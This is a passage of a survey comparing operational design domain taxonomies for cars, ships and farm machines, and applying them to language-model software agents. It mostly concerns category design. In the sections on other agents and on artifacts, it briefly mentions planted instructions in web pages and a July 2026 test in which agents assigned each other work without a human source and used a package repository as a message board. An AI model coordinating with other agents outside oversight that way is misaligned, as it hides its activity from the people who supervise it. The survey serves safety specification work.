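Schubert, Nolte and colleagues (2023) write in *ODD-Centric Contextual Sensitivity Analysis Applied To A Non-Linear Vehicle Dynamics Model* that the three-way split is consistent with both the five-layer and the six-layer model. The five-layer model fits easily, because its first three layers together make up scenery and the other two match the remaining categories. The sixth layer, the digital one, fits less neatly. Schubert and colleagues place connectivity under environmental conditions, but the digital layer also includes the changing colours of a traffic light, which are scenery under PAS 1883.

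PEGASUS engineers store scenarios in a database arranged by layer, then run them in simulation, on proving grounds and finally in real traffic. This tests the vehicle but doesn't show whether six is the right number of layers. Brettin and colleagues summarise work by Hans and Walter, who used the layers to compare automated driving with remote driving, in which a person steers from elsewhere, and found that the two had different strengths. This is slightly better evidence for the layers, because it shows they were at least fine enough to distinguish two kinds of system.

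Brettin and colleagues also describe a joint taxonomy by Mendiboure and colleagues, who compared existing schemes and found that all were related to SAE's definition of an ODD but differed slightly in their number of categories. The joint taxonomy's six categories are physical infrastructure, scenery, environmental conditions, traffic conditions, digital infrastructure and vehicle capabilities. Comparing schemes is a good way to find categories that one committee overlooked, but it cannot show whether a category helps people check a condition. Having both physical infrastructure and scenery makes it harder to give each condition a single place, since a bridge could go under either.

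Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024), in *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, found ISO 34503 too detailed for comparing products. They kept only the attributes that vary most with a vehicle's use or most influence its technical abilities. These are country, road users, road types, environmental conditions and speed, plus an open category for anything else. A vehicle's ODD then fits on one line. For example, "US | ★ | H+ | NR | v3 | none" means that the vehicle drives in the United States among all road users, on motorways including their construction sites, by day or night, in dry or wet weather, at under 60 kilometres an hour. The taxonomy has no heading for connectivity, and it gives the vehicle's own speed, which Khastgir puts under dynamic elements, a separate heading. The right top-level categories thus depend partly on who will read them. A buyer comparing two software agents might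 want a similar one-line summary, but a developer would need more detail to test an agent.

### Ships and shared control

Autonomous ships need a different specification mainly because people will continue to help run them. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, explain that large ships cost more than cars and can do more damage, so a control centre on shore is worth paying for. Ships also move slowly, which gives an operator time to understand a situation before taking over. A computer can model weather and obstacles, but it cannot predict what a person steering another ship will do.

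Rødseth and colleagues found that the ODD for cars leaves out what humans are responsible for, and that guidelines for approving autonomous ships usually tie approval to one geographic area, so moving or selling a ship may require a costly new approval. They proposed an "operational envelope" with two parts. The state space covers external conditions, such as wind and traffic density, and the ship's internal condition, such as the state of its engine and sensors. The function mapping assigns each function, for example navigation or cargo handling, to automation, a human or both, depending on the state.

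For each function, the mapping must give every state in the envelope exactly one assignment. The rule against two assignments would catch mistakes in an agent's ODD. For example, the developer of a travel-booking agent might write that a person approves every payment above £300, and also that the agent pays without approval for regular customers. A £400 ticket for a regular customer then has two assignments, and nobody can tell from the ODD whether the agent should wait for approval.

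Rødseth and colleagues also define when a handover is safe. The shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe must exceed the longest time an operator may need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The operator's time might be 20 minutes if the crew is asleep, or one minute if they are awake and doing something else. When several functions run at once, the shortest deadline among them applies.

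This rule would apply to software almost unchanged. If a booking site holds seats for 15 minutes and the person who approves payments may take 20, the agent cannot rely on her, however careful she is. A rule that only requires a human to approve payments would miss this problem.

To show how the envelope works, Rødseth and colleagues divided a round trip between Orkanger and Trondheim in Norway into 20 legs and port operations, ten in each direction. They generalised these into six use cases and then into eight assignments covering energy production, cargo handling and navigation. They also compared the envelope with approval guidelines from Norway's maritime authority and five classification societies, which set technical standards for ships. Most of its elements already appeared in the required documents, although several guidelines did not explicitly require a description of how a ship's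 technical condition affected its functions. Lloyd's Register was the only organisation that did not discuss how humans and automation divide responsibility, but it has since proposed a refined envelope that includes this division.

The comparison suggests that the envelope could fit into existing approval procedures, but neither exercise tested it on a ship in service. Rødseth and colleagues acknowledge that ensuring the envelope is complete is still a research problem.

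They expect the envelope to make re-approval easier. If each use case in a new area falls within one that the authority has already approved, that approval should carry over. This is plausible for a ship, because a new harbour can largely be described by ranges of depth, traffic density and similar quantities. A new booking site is harder to describe this way. It could match the old one in latency and number of changes per hour and still have a layout that the agent cannot use, so the developer would need to test the agent there as well.

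### Farm machines that change the field

*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, by a team from the farm-machinery maker CLAAS and two German universities, identifies three differences between farm machines and cars. Farm machines can be much wider, with some sprayers exceeding 48 metres. They usually work at no more than 20 kilometres an hour, so they can stop within a short distance. Their work also continuously changes the field. Tractors drive in order to do this work, and the team concluded that road ODDs had no place to describe it.

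They therefore replaced scenery with a broader heading, operational context, and divided it into process and scenery. A process entry consists of a starting attribute, one or more triggers and a final attribute. For example, crop height changes from 70 to 20 centimetres when the crop meets the cutter bar. They also added a seventh layer, for processes, to the PEGASUS model.

This is the closest match in any vehicle scheme for an agent that edits its own resources. A ticket changes from held to booked when the payment goes through, and a file changes from present to missing when the agent deletes it. Entries in this form would also help a specifier find actions the agent cannot undo. If another entry leads from "booked" back to "held" or "cancelled", the agent can reverse the purchase, perhaps for a fee. If no entry leads back from "missing", the ODD should require a backup. The comparison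 is weaker for open-ended requests such as tidying a folder, because a farmer chooses cultivation or harvesting before the machine starts.

The framework also uses a new criterion to separate scenery from environment. Scenery is what people can alter with finite effort, and environment is what they cannot reasonably alter, such as temperature or sunlight. The environment also includes time of day, which has no obvious place in PAS 1883, and dust from the machine's own work. Dust conflicts with the criterion because the machine can reduce it by stopping, much as an agent can end a rate limit it caused. For software, the criterion would put a company's own database under scenery and another company's website under environment, along with cloud outages. Grouping websites with outages would be unhelpful, because an engineer checks a website by reading it and an outage by measuring it.

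The team checked an example ODD for an autonomous cultivator against six invented scenarios. The first draft allowed any field in Europe. A scenario in the Austrian foothills led them to exclude steep slopes, and one with snow on the ground led them to exclude frozen soil. After two more scenarios they narrowed the ODD to Germany and one model of implement. They also excluded people at least two metres tall, because the imagined detection software might misclassify them as trees.

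Excluding tall people from the ODD does not keep them away from the machine, as with attackers and software agents. To know that it had left its ODD, the machine would need to detect someone it is not designed to detect. The exercise shows how scenarios expose gaps in an ODD, but it is weak evidence for the new category because the scenarios came from a model that already had a process layer, and both the machine's limits and the fields were hypothetical. A better test would have engineers specify the same harvest with and without the process category, and compare the hazards they missed.

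### Which additions help with software agents

The table shows where each scheme places six kinds of condition. "None" means that the scheme has no top-level heading for it.

| Scheme | Fixed surroundings | Weather and light | Other parties | Digital information | The machine itself | The work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAS 1883 and ISO 34503 | Scenery | Environmental conditions | Dynamic elements | Under environmental conditions | Under dynamic elements | None |
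| Thorn and colleagues, for NHTSA | Physical infrastructure; zones | Environmental conditions | Objects | Connectivity | None | None |
| Six-layer model | Road; infrastructure; temporary changes | Environmental conditions | Dynamic objects | Digital information | None | None |
| Mendiboure and colleagues | Physical infrastructure; scenery | Environmental conditions | Traffic conditions | Digital infrastructure | Vehicle capabilities | None |
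| Rødseth and colleagues, for ships | Environment | Environment | Environment | None | System | Function mapping |
| *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* | Scenery | Environment | Dynamic objects | Under environment | Under dynamic objects | Process |

Three of the six schemes have a heading for digital information, but it would be the least useful category for software agents. Digital messages are a distinct and fairly small part of a car's surroundings, while the websites, instructions and attacks an agent encounters are all digital, so the category would contain nearly everything. NHTSA's narrower heading, connectivity, would be more useful because an engineer can check which services the agent can reach before asking what those services contain.

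A heading for the machine itself would help more, but researchers disagree about whether it belongs in a taxonomy. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, argues that "ODD taxonomy" is a misnomer because an ODD belongs to one vehicle and changes with its sensors and design, while ISO's categories sort the surroundings that all vehicles share. In Shakeri's view, a vehicle's capabilities determine which part of the surroundings its ODD covers and are not a category within it. But Shakeri's example limits the vehicle to 60 kilometres an hour and treats that speed as an attribute of the operating domain, which the paper defines as the physical surroundings. Since even a paper about this distinction lists a property of the vehicle among the surroundings, anyone specifying an agent's operating domain probably needs a heading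 for the machine, which the Chinese standards on operational design conditions already provide.

Brettin and colleagues use capability as a boundary instead. In their example, an automated car cannot handle a construction site, so a remote operator drives it through. If the connection fails there, the operator loses control and the car's own system is outside its ODD. Several members of the team had earlier simulated a car braking in a straight line on an urban road with another vehicle behind it, and judged this unsafe under their assumptions. The team therefore proposes allowing remote driving only where a dedicated system on board can bring the car to a low-risk stop without the connection. So far they have demonstrated the idea only in a worked example.

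The same boundary would suit an agent that edits records on a distant server. Many databases can automatically discard an incomplete group of changes if the agent loses its connection. An ODD could allow edits that span several records only where the server does this, and only single changes elsewhere.

Only the ship and farm schemes make the work itself a top-level category, and it is the addition that agents need most. The farm version describes what an action does to its object, and the ship version records who performs it. An agent working in the charity's folder needs both, because deleting a file is a different change from summarising it and may require a different person's approval.

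The headings that apply only to physical space are mostly those that describe the ground. Road geometry, slope and machine width have no useful counterpart in software. The PEGASUS layer for temporary changes is an exception, since a specifier could use it to record maintenance and pop-ups separately from a site's normal design. Al-Shareefy and colleagues wanted an ODD for a drone, found that road taxonomies did not cover aircraft, and proposed a new general scheme that first separates natural from man-made surroundings. The natural half would be nearly empty for a software agent. The scheme also keeps the old difficulty of separating static objects from changing ones, since traffic signals are listed as static in their review of road schemes and as changing in the new scheme.

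None of the six schemes in the table has a heading for who may instruct the machine. The nearest additions come from shipping. *Learning to Swim*, a proposal for a ship whose bridge can go without a watch for eight hours, includes regulatory restrictions in the ODD. The function mapping of Rødseth and colleagues records whether a human is responsible for a task, but not which human. A software agent that books travel and waits for a person to approve each payment would satisfy the mapping even if that person worked for the hotel.

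## Categories proposed for AI systems and language-model agents

Unlike the vehicle schemes, the ODDs that researchers write for AI systems cover uses, people, permissions and rules at length, but most have no obvious category for a slow website.

### Khlaaf's five categories

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a position paper published by the security company Trail of Bits, was an early attempt at a general ODD taxonomy for AI. Khlaaf argues that most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties without considering where people will use it. A general model may both answer medical questions and write advertisements, so an auditor can never finish checking every use. She points out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in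 general.

Khlaaf started from the taxonomy that Thorn and colleagues wrote for NHTSA. She kept its structure of categories and subcategories but replaced the headings, which she considered specific to cars.

| Category | Examples | Why Khlaaf includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | Health, law, finance, journalism | The same fault has different causes and consequences in different fields |
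| Users or agents | End users, data owners, people whose data the system uses, human supervisors | Vague descriptions of people's roles obscure risks |
| Vector | Sensors, training data, model, interfaces, deployment | It helps to show how far a hazard can spread |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, race, religion | Most harms from AI fall disproportionately on protected groups |
| Assets | Computing power, data, tools, staff, money | Security failures can affect safety |

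"Agents" here means people who take part in building, running or supervising a system, not software. Khlaaf divides human supervision into nine roles, taken from a typology by legal scholars. They include a corrective role and friction, which means slowing the system down. This distinction would help whoever writes the specification set the approver's workload. Eighteen seconds per request may be enough to slow a runaway software agent, but it is too short to find an error in a complicated booking.

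The category also covers people whom the vehicle standards do not, such as former employees whose addresses appear in a spreadsheet. They are neither movable objects nor parties who can influence the agent. Khlaaf calls such people data subjects, so an engineer who works through her list will at least consider them.

Khlaaf's taxonomy gives so much space to people and harms because of how she defines safety. She considers a system safe if it does not harm its surroundings. In her view, a system that does exactly what its developer intended, or that meets a requirement to align with human values, can therefore still be dangerous. Developers may include such values in an ODD but do not have to.

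### One row of the hazard table

Khlaaf turns her categories into the columns of a table in which each row describes one hazard. One of her rows concerns a program that looks for skin cancer in images. The hazard is that the training data do not properly represent some groups of patients, and the trigger is that someone uses the program on non-white skin. The row then has one entry from each category:

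- Application: human health
- User: end user
- Vector: training data
- Protected characteristic: race
- Asset: data

The program could miss a cancer or classify it as benign. The assessor then gives the hazard a risk index that combines severity with frequency, which in Khlaaf's template is 2B ("critical" and "probable"). Each mitigation becomes a safety requirement, and the assessor recalculates the index until no unacceptable risk remains. Khlaaf acknowledges that estimating how often AI systems fail is an open problem, so the 2B rating is illustrative rather than measured.

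The row has space for only one kind of person, and "end user" is a doubtful choice. If a doctor runs the program, she is the end user, but the patient who might die is what Khlaaf calls a model subject. An assessor who fills in one entry per column could easily record the wrong person.

Khlaaf wants assessors to go through all the subcategories and consider the hazards that arise from their interaction. Even for a single application, the examples she lists allow more than 30,000 combinations of person, vector, characteristic and asset. Assessors would have to pick the ones that look dangerous, so the method still depends on their ability to foresee hazards, which it was meant to supplement.

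She also remarks that the subcategories overlap. In the skin cancer row, for example, data appear as both the vector and the asset. She advises reading each entry according to the purpose of its category, so the vector is where the hazard arises and the asset is what the organisation could lose.

This overlap is harmless in a hazard table, because every hazard needs an entry in every column. It is a problem in an ODD, where each condition should have only one place, because a customer database could go under either vector or assets.

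### Are training data an operating condition?

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the target environment for which developers built an AI system. On that definition, good training data represent the ODD but are not part of it, since developers ordinarily finish training a model before anyone uses it.

The skin cancer example supports this view. The operating condition is the patient's skin tone, which a nurse can see before she uses the program. The limit comes from the training data, which she cannot inspect and would not need to if the ODD gave the range of skin tones for which the developer had evidence. An ODD that excluded patients with darker skin would be accurate but hard to defend, which is a good reason to collect better data.

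Model parameters fail for a similar reason. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023), which claims that any piece of software has an ODD, divides every computing system into a computation and a model of its operating context. A language model's parameters belong to the computation. *Elements of Agentic Systems*, from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, likewise lists the language model as a component of an agent, along with tools, instructions and memory.

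Khlaaf's categories could be defended as a way of assessing risk, which starts long before deployment. Another of her rows concerns a worker who labels hateful material to train a model to recognise it, and suffers lasting distress as a result. An ODD for the finished product would not record that harm, but a risk assessment should. This is a convincing reason to keep training data in the assessment, though it does not make them an operating condition.

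Systems that keep learning are an exception. If a company retrains its AI travel agent every week on customers' messages, training data arrive while the agent is in service, and an attacker could write some of them. Who can send those messages would then be an operating condition in the ordinary sense.

Khlaaf's categories are also hard to turn into limits because their entries are labels without ranges. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, by contrast, describes an ODD taxonomy as a set of parameters with ranges, such as a car's speed or an aircraft's altitude.

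Latency and load have no subcategory. Computing power is an asset, and Khlaaf wants organisations to consider the availability of their assets, so an overload on the company's own server fits there. A slow booking site belongs to someone else, so the nearest heading is the interface, under vector. Neither heading requires a unit or a threshold, so a developer could fill in every column and still release an agent that misses its deadline whenever a service takes more than 18 seconds to reply.

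### An ODD as a set of world states

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, wrote their definition specifically for agents built on language models. Their main claim is that no single safeguard can certify an agent, because the necessary information arrives at three different times. They therefore propose three layers of checks:

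- The user layer checks the request and the agent's plan against policy before the agent observes anything.
- The operational layer checks the surroundings, once the agent has observed them.
- The functional layer checks the agent's actions while it carries them out.

The ODD belongs to the operational layer. If W is the set of all world states that the agent could reach, the ODD is the subset W_ODD in which it is certified to act. Software estimates the current state from sensor data and classifies it as valid or invalid. The same estimate always produces the same classification, so an auditor can reproduce it. Uncertainty is taken into account before this step, when the estimated probability of being outside the ODD determines the width of the safety margin.

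Bensalem and colleagues describe world states along five dimensions. The last column of the table is an inference.

| Dimension | Examples | Nearest vehicle category |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Geometry, obstacles, dynamics | Scenery and dynamic elements |
| Perceptual | Sensor availability, visibility | Environmental conditions, for visibility only |
| Contextual | Time of day, occupancy, access restrictions | Dynamic elements for occupancy, scenery for access |
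| Governance | Authorisation regimes, policy zones | Mostly none, though scenery includes areas with their own regulations |
| Social or normative | Restricted roles, privacy constraints | None |

They say that the physical, perceptual and contextual dimensions follow established ODD formalisms, citing ISO 34503. Most of the conditions do, but they are grouped differently, and none of the three dimensions matches an ISO category. They add the governance and social dimensions to cover the institutions in which agents work, because hospital policy may forbid a robot from being in a crowded corridor that it is physically able to cross. They want the ODD to record whether the agent's presence is legitimate as well as whether it can cope with the conditions.

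Treating the ODD as a set of whole states has an advantage over a checklist, because a state can combine several conditions. If a robot is safe in a dim corridor and in a crowded one, but not in a corridor that is both, the set can leave out the states that are both dim and crowded. However, Bensalem and colleagues also treat the five dimensions as independently certifiable, while acknowledging that they may interact. An engineer who certified lighting and occupancy separately would approve the dim, crowded corridor even though the robot is unsafe there.

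### The care-home robot

The running example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, check on each resident's hydration and wellbeing, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. A language model turns these instructions into a plan.

The user layer rejects any plan that leaves out the water, enters a room during rest hours without the caregiver's permission, or goes through a bathroom with the cameras on. The operational layer then finds a clinical procedure under way in Room 15, blocks that visit, and notifies the caregiver. The corridor to Room 12 is poorly lit but still within the ODD if the robot stays below a certain speed. On the way, a resident steps into the corridor, and the functional layer makes the robot wait. In Room 18 someone has moved the furniture, so the functional layer sends an updated obstacle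 map back to the operational layer.

Several conditions in this example fit in two places. Rest hours are a rule in the user layer, but time of day is also a contextual dimension of the ODD. Cameras in bathrooms are an ethical matter for the user layer and a privacy constraint in the social dimension. Bensalem and colleagues reasonably answer that a rule is available before the robot moves, whereas the state of a room is not. The layers are therefore more useful than the five dimensions for deciding when to check a condition.

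They also estimate how often the robot would be safe. In their illustration, the user layer succeeds 95% of the time, the operational layer succeeds in 94% of the cases that pass the user layer, and the functional layer succeeds in 96% of those that pass both. Multiplying these rates gives 85.7%. If the operational layer's rate fell to 78%, the overall rate would drop to about 71%, and improving the other layers could not raise it above 78%.

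The argument from multiplication is sound, but the figures are weak evidence about real agents. Another formula that the paper calls exact gives 82.6% for the same robot, so the illustrative inputs are inconsistent. The estimate for the operational layer starts from *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025), a text benchmark that measures whether a model appropriately accepts or refuses users' queries. Bensalem and colleagues report that models failed to detect 12.24% of off-topic queries, and 70.72% when the queries were disguised. They then assume that a purpose-built checker would be right 90% of the time. The benchmark does not test whether a model would notice that a room is closed.

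### The autonomy envelope

Bensalem and colleagues limit what an agent may do inside its ODD with an autonomy envelope, E(ŵ) = (L, Π, H), where ŵ is the estimated state of the world. L is the agent's level of autonomy, Π is the set of actions and tools it may use, and H is the longest it may work before a checkpoint. The envelope depends on ŵ, so it can shrink when conditions get worse, and the operational layer must guarantee that any change in response is conservative.

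The care-home example gives no values for L or H. For a travel agent, the envelope might allow searching, booking and paying, with a checkpoint every 20 actions, while the booking site works normally. If confirmations started to go missing, it might allow only searching, with a checkpoint every five actions.

This separation would help with the charity's shared folder, where summarising is safe and deleting is not. The specifier could include the folder in the ODD and set an envelope whose Π contains reading but not deleting whenever other people can edit the files. The description of the surroundings would stay the same on Monday and Tuesday, and the agent would still refuse to delete anything.

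The envelope cannot check an agent's purpose, such as why it reads a traveller's medical notes. Bensalem and colleagues would leave that to the user layer, which checks whether a plan matches the user's intent and follows policy.

### Physical and perceptual conditions without a body

Bensalem and colleagues describe agents that act through tools or physical execution, so their dimensions should also apply to a program that only books train tickets. Their extended example, however, is entirely about a robot with wheels and an arm.

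"Physical" could refer to the computer on which the agent runs. A lack of memory can stop a task, but the developer chooses the hardware, so it belongs with the agent's configuration. "Physical" could also refer to the layout of the resources, with the links between pages as the geometry, a pop-up over a button as an obstacle, and the way a database responds to an edit as the dynamics. This reading works, but it is the scenery category under a less suitable name. Specifiers would also have to decide whether a login page is a physical obstacle or a contextual access restriction, for no benefit.

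"Perceptual" transfers much better. A tool that returns data is the agent's equivalent of a sensor, and a search that returns only part of a list is like poor visibility. The dimension also covers how the agent reads a page. Under the vehicle standards, the page's design would be scenery, and the method of reading it would have no clear place. But Ishmam and Marino found that the two affect success jointly, so it makes sense to record them together.

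Latency fits these categories only partly. A specifier could treat a slow service that supplies information as a sensor that is sometimes unavailable. A slow payment service takes instructions instead, so its latency would have to go under physical dynamics. Load on a service resembles occupancy, which is contextual. One overloaded booking site could therefore appear under three dimensions.

The functional layer is also less distinct for software. Bensalem and colleagues argue that nobody can check a movement before it happens, and that physical actions are generally irreversible on the timescale of a plan. But if a database can discard an incomplete group of changes, a program can often make its last check of those changes before they take effect. The argument still holds for some software actions, such as sending an email, which cannot be undone this way.

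The five dimensions do not cover other agents, as the paper acknowledges. The user layer certifies a request from one human principal but provides no assurance about messages from other agents. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that would trace every incoming instruction back to a verified human. In OpenAI's July 2026 test, such a layer should have found no human behind the work that one agent was assigning to others. Text planted in a web page is harder to trace, because the agent must first recognise it as an instruction.

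### Governance and social context

The boundary between the governance and social dimensions is unclear, since a restricted role is usually also a matter of authorisation. Suppose a manager asks an AI travel agent to list a colleague's trips to a cancer clinic. If the manager has no right to see travel records, the request breaks a governance constraint. If he may see them to control costs, the request still breaks a social constraint because it intrudes on the colleague's privacy.

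The distinction is worth keeping because software can look up the manager's access rights in a directory, whereas social expectations are often unwritten and people disagree about them. A developer therefore cannot settle every case in advance.

*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) proposes a way to specify part of the social dimension. It adds a hierarchy of goals to a traffic agent's ODD, showing which goals the agent may sacrifice for others. It also sets conditions for entering and leaving the domain, and names the authority that takes over on exit. In its example, a vehicle on a motorway may trade off emissions, travel time and smooth traffic flow, but it may enter this domain only if it does not plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds. The exit conditions exist because an agent may not be entitled to resolve conflicts between social expectations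 alone.

A travel-booking agent could use the same format. It might be free to choose between a cheaper flight and a shorter one, but have to ask the traveller before giving up a wheelchair-accessible room. Such a rule is easier to test than a general instruction to respect social norms, but it only works for conflicts that the specifier has foreseen. The original example also comes from driving, where the goals are few and fairly easy to measure.

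### Envelopes made of permissions

More recent proposals for office software start from what the agent may do. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an Agent Operational Envelope with five parts, and use it to decide whether a company should release an agent. Their example is an agent that checks for money laundering:

- Permissions: it may flag suspicious activity, file two kinds of report and escalate a case, but not approve loans or execute trades.
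- Domain scope: it may reason about money laundering, customer identity and sanctions.
- Safety properties: it must never tell a customer that it has filed a report about them.
- Governance constraints: it must follow the relevant US financial regulations.
- Autonomy level: it may act within its bounds, but must escalate when uncertain.

The scale has four autonomy levels. At L0 the agent only makes suggestions, at L1 a person approves its plan, at L2 it acts alone unless it is uncertain, and at L3 it reports after acting. Bensalem and colleagues could use this scale for L in their envelope.

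Tuan and Sanyal propose the envelope because, they argue, a safety claim means little unless it specifies the conditions under which it applies. They derive its five parts from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, rules and measures, and use the same ontology to generate tests. In a pilot with 1,800 scenarios, tests from the ontology covered 48.3% of regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for tests built around invented types of user. The ontology tests' advantage over ordinary prompting was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The pilot compared methods of generating tests, so it provides no evidence that an envelope should have these five parts.

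One of their own cases suggests that the envelope is incomplete. An agent at a Vietnamese bank screened new customers in a trial that ran alongside the normal process. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a rule for converting names dropped the accents from Vietnamese letters. The agent had used permitted actions within its permitted subjects. The envelope could classify the missed matches as breaches of a regulation, but it had no entry for their cause, the form in which names reached the agent. A vehicle engineer would class this as scenery, like lane markings that the car cannot read.

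In *AI-GRACE*, Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) also propose an operating envelope, which covers accounts, data, tools, counterparties, limits and the conditions for escalation. They developed it because a risk assessment may show that a model is trustworthy without showing whether the company's systems can enforce the necessary boundaries. The same model might answer questions in one deployment and change customer records in another.

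Cuneo and colleagues place latency and capacity outside the envelope, in a separate risk domain called operational resilience. This lets the people who run the servers take responsibility for them, but the envelope then cannot easily express a limit that depends on latency, such as allowing payments only while the booking site replies within five seconds. They have a good rule for avoiding double entries, which assigns cost to resilience when it threatens to interrupt the service and to the domain for mission and value when it makes the project uneconomic. They apply the framework only to a fictional bank, and say that tests are still needed to show whether it improves decisions.

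*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts the vehicle industry's levels of automation, but attaches the operating domain to a policy instead of an agent. The domain is the part of the world in which the policy is valid, and the system returns to an earlier stable state where a car would stop. At Level 3, the system may take only actions of low or moderate criticality without continuous supervision, and must escalate anything outside its domain. At Level 4, it may also take highly critical actions, but within a bounded domain. Attaching the domain to a policy suits a company whose agents share the same rules, since it only has to define the conditions for a refund once. But two agents that follow the same refund policy may tolerate very different delays and page layouts, so each would still need its own limits.

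### Where the vehicle categories survive

*Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) keeps more of the vehicle conditions. It recommends an operational envelope that specifies geographic and network scope, traffic and weather, sensing and data latency, permitted actions, model and tool versions, human supervision, fallback resources and excluded cases. It reserves the term ODD for vehicles and uses "envelope" for other transport applications to avoid redefining the vehicle industry's term. This is the most complete of the lists for someone writing a specification, and it treats latency as a separate condition. But it has no top-level categories to guide how it should be organised or extended.

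*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) matches the three-way split more closely, taking its terms from ISO 34503 for a system that detects drones. It classes intruding drones and birds as dynamic elements and the landscape as scenery, and keeps environmental conditions as a category. It also classes the sun as scenery, with its position in the sky as an attribute, whereas Khastgir classes daylight as an environmental condition. The team had to decide again where to draw the line between object and condition, even for a camera pointed at the sky.

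The drone detector does not act on its surroundings, but it observes a physical scene, so the vehicle categories need little adjustment. No published scheme for software agents appears to keep all three categories. This is only weak evidence that the categories do not suit software agents, because none of the proposals seems to have tried the three-way split and rejected it. Tuan and Sanyal, for example, began with a company's roles and regulations, so they were unlikely to notice that they had left out environmental conditions such as weather.

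## Categories from research on software environments

A multi-agent system is a set of programs that pursue their own goals in a shared environment. Researchers building these systems had to divide that environment into parts years before language models could use tools. Their best-known division is not based on road driving, so using it does not require deciding what "movable" means for a file.

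### Agents, artifacts and workspaces

Omicini, Ricci and Viroli (2008), in *Artifacts in the A&A meta-model for multi-agent systems*, define an agent as an autonomous computational entity, meaning it controls its own course of action. Other programs can give it information but cannot call it like a function, and it can refuse a request. An artifact is a computational entity for agents to use. It has no goals and reacts when an agent operates it. A workspace contains agents and artifacts.

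The model comes partly from activity theory, a school of psychology with Soviet origins that studies how tools shape human work. Omicini and colleagues complained that agent research dealt mostly with how agents talk to one another and almost ignored what they use. They intend their definitions, including that of "agent", only for this model.

Omicini and colleagues deliberately leave mobility, intelligence and the ability to learn out of their definition of an agent. In a simulation of a crowd at a tube station, they would model the people as agents and the sliding doors, signs and barriers as artifacts, although the doors move. By the same reasoning, the scheduled job that rewrites every price at midnight is an agent, because no other program has to operate it. This inference fits their view that an agent's goals can be implicit in its code. By this criterion, the job is therefore among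 the things an engineer has to watch.

An artifact's designer gives it a function, but an agent may use it for another purpose, which Omicini and colleagues call its destination. For example, the agents in OpenAI's July 2026 test used a package repository as a message board.

### A web page, a queue and a chatbot

Omicini and colleagues list web pages and databases among the things that are not agents. *Integrating Heterogeneous Agent Programming Platforms within Artifact-Based Environments* (Ricci, Piunti and colleagues, 2008) describes an artifact as a "passive, dynamic, stateful entity", so a page can change every second and still be an artifact. The people who write on the page, including any who plant text to steer the reader, are agents acting through it.

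Ricci and colleagues compare an artifact to a coffee machine, which has buttons, a display that anyone can read at any time, and a sound that plays once when the coffee is ready. Web pages have equivalents of all three. An agent can reread a displayed price just before paying, but if a booking confirmation appears for only five seconds, an agent that is computing during that time misses it and cannot read it later. An ODD could exclude sites that confirm bookings only in this way.

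A shared queue is hard to place in the vehicle categories because it stays at one address while its contents come and go. In the agents-and-artifacts model, the queue is an artifact, and the programs that add and remove jobs are agents. Suppose two copies of the travel agent take booking changes from one queue. If reading a job and removing it are separate steps, both copies may read the same job and each buy the ticket. Ricci and colleagues require each step of an artifact's operation to be atomic, meaning that nothing else can interfere partway through. If the queue hands over and removes a job in one such step, only one copy can get it. The specifier can check the queue's documentation for this without predicting how many agents will be working at once.

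A chatbot behind a programming interface is the hardest of the three to classify. Suppose the travel agent sends questions to an airline's chatbot. The chatbot computes only when another program calls it, which makes it an artifact, but it can also decline to answer, which is a mark of an agent. It would be a poor artifact in any case, because Omicini and colleagues want artifacts to behave predictably, and a language model may answer the same question in two ways. It may also forget what it is told. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) explain in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that a fact given to a language model in a prompt lasts only for that query or session. If the travel agent mentions on Monday that the traveller uses a wheelchair, the chatbot will not have that information on Tuesday unless the airline has stored it elsewhere.

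If the airline later let the chatbot contact customers on its own initiative, the chatbot would be an agent under any definition, but its interface could look the same. The specifier is safer listing the chatbot twice, once as a resource with a release and a response time, and once as an acting party that may send requests. This breaks the rule that each condition should have one place, but the two entries need different checks.

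The criterion also casts doubt on whether the travel agent is itself an agent, since it starts work when somebody sends it a request. Bădică and colleagues warn that many language-model systems labelled "multi-agent" may lack genuine autonomy, and some of them, strictly by the 2008 model, may be artifacts that people use. This matters little for an ODD, because the reader knows from the start which system it describes.

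### Rules and links between workspaces

Omicini and colleagues left the workspace mostly undeveloped. Ricci and colleagues use it to spread a system over several computers and to control access. Each workspace has roles, and each role has rules about which artifacts its holders may use. The charity's shared folder could be a workspace in which employees may edit files and the outside accountant may only add them. Administrators, who can be people or agents, may change the roles and rules while the system runs, so a specifier also needs to know who the administrators are.

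A workspace specifies both a zone and an agent's permissions inside it, which none of the vehicle categories does. It does not show whether the agent can use those permissions safely.

An agent limited to one workspace can still affect others, because artifacts in different workspaces can be linked. For example, deleting a calendar entry may cause a mail server in another workspace to send a cancellation to 40 guests. An ODD that lists only what the agent operates would leave out the mail server, so the specifier has to identify what each artifact triggers in others.

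The model has no heading for ambient conditions such as load or a cloud outage. In the system that Ricci and colleagues built, an agent can set a time limit each time it uses an artifact. If the artifact is busy, the agent waits until it is free or the limit expires. The use counts as successful once the operation has started, whether or not it finishes. This distinction helps an agent that has sent a booking request and heard nothing back. But an outage that slows ten services would appear as ten separate delays, and the model has no place to record their common cause.

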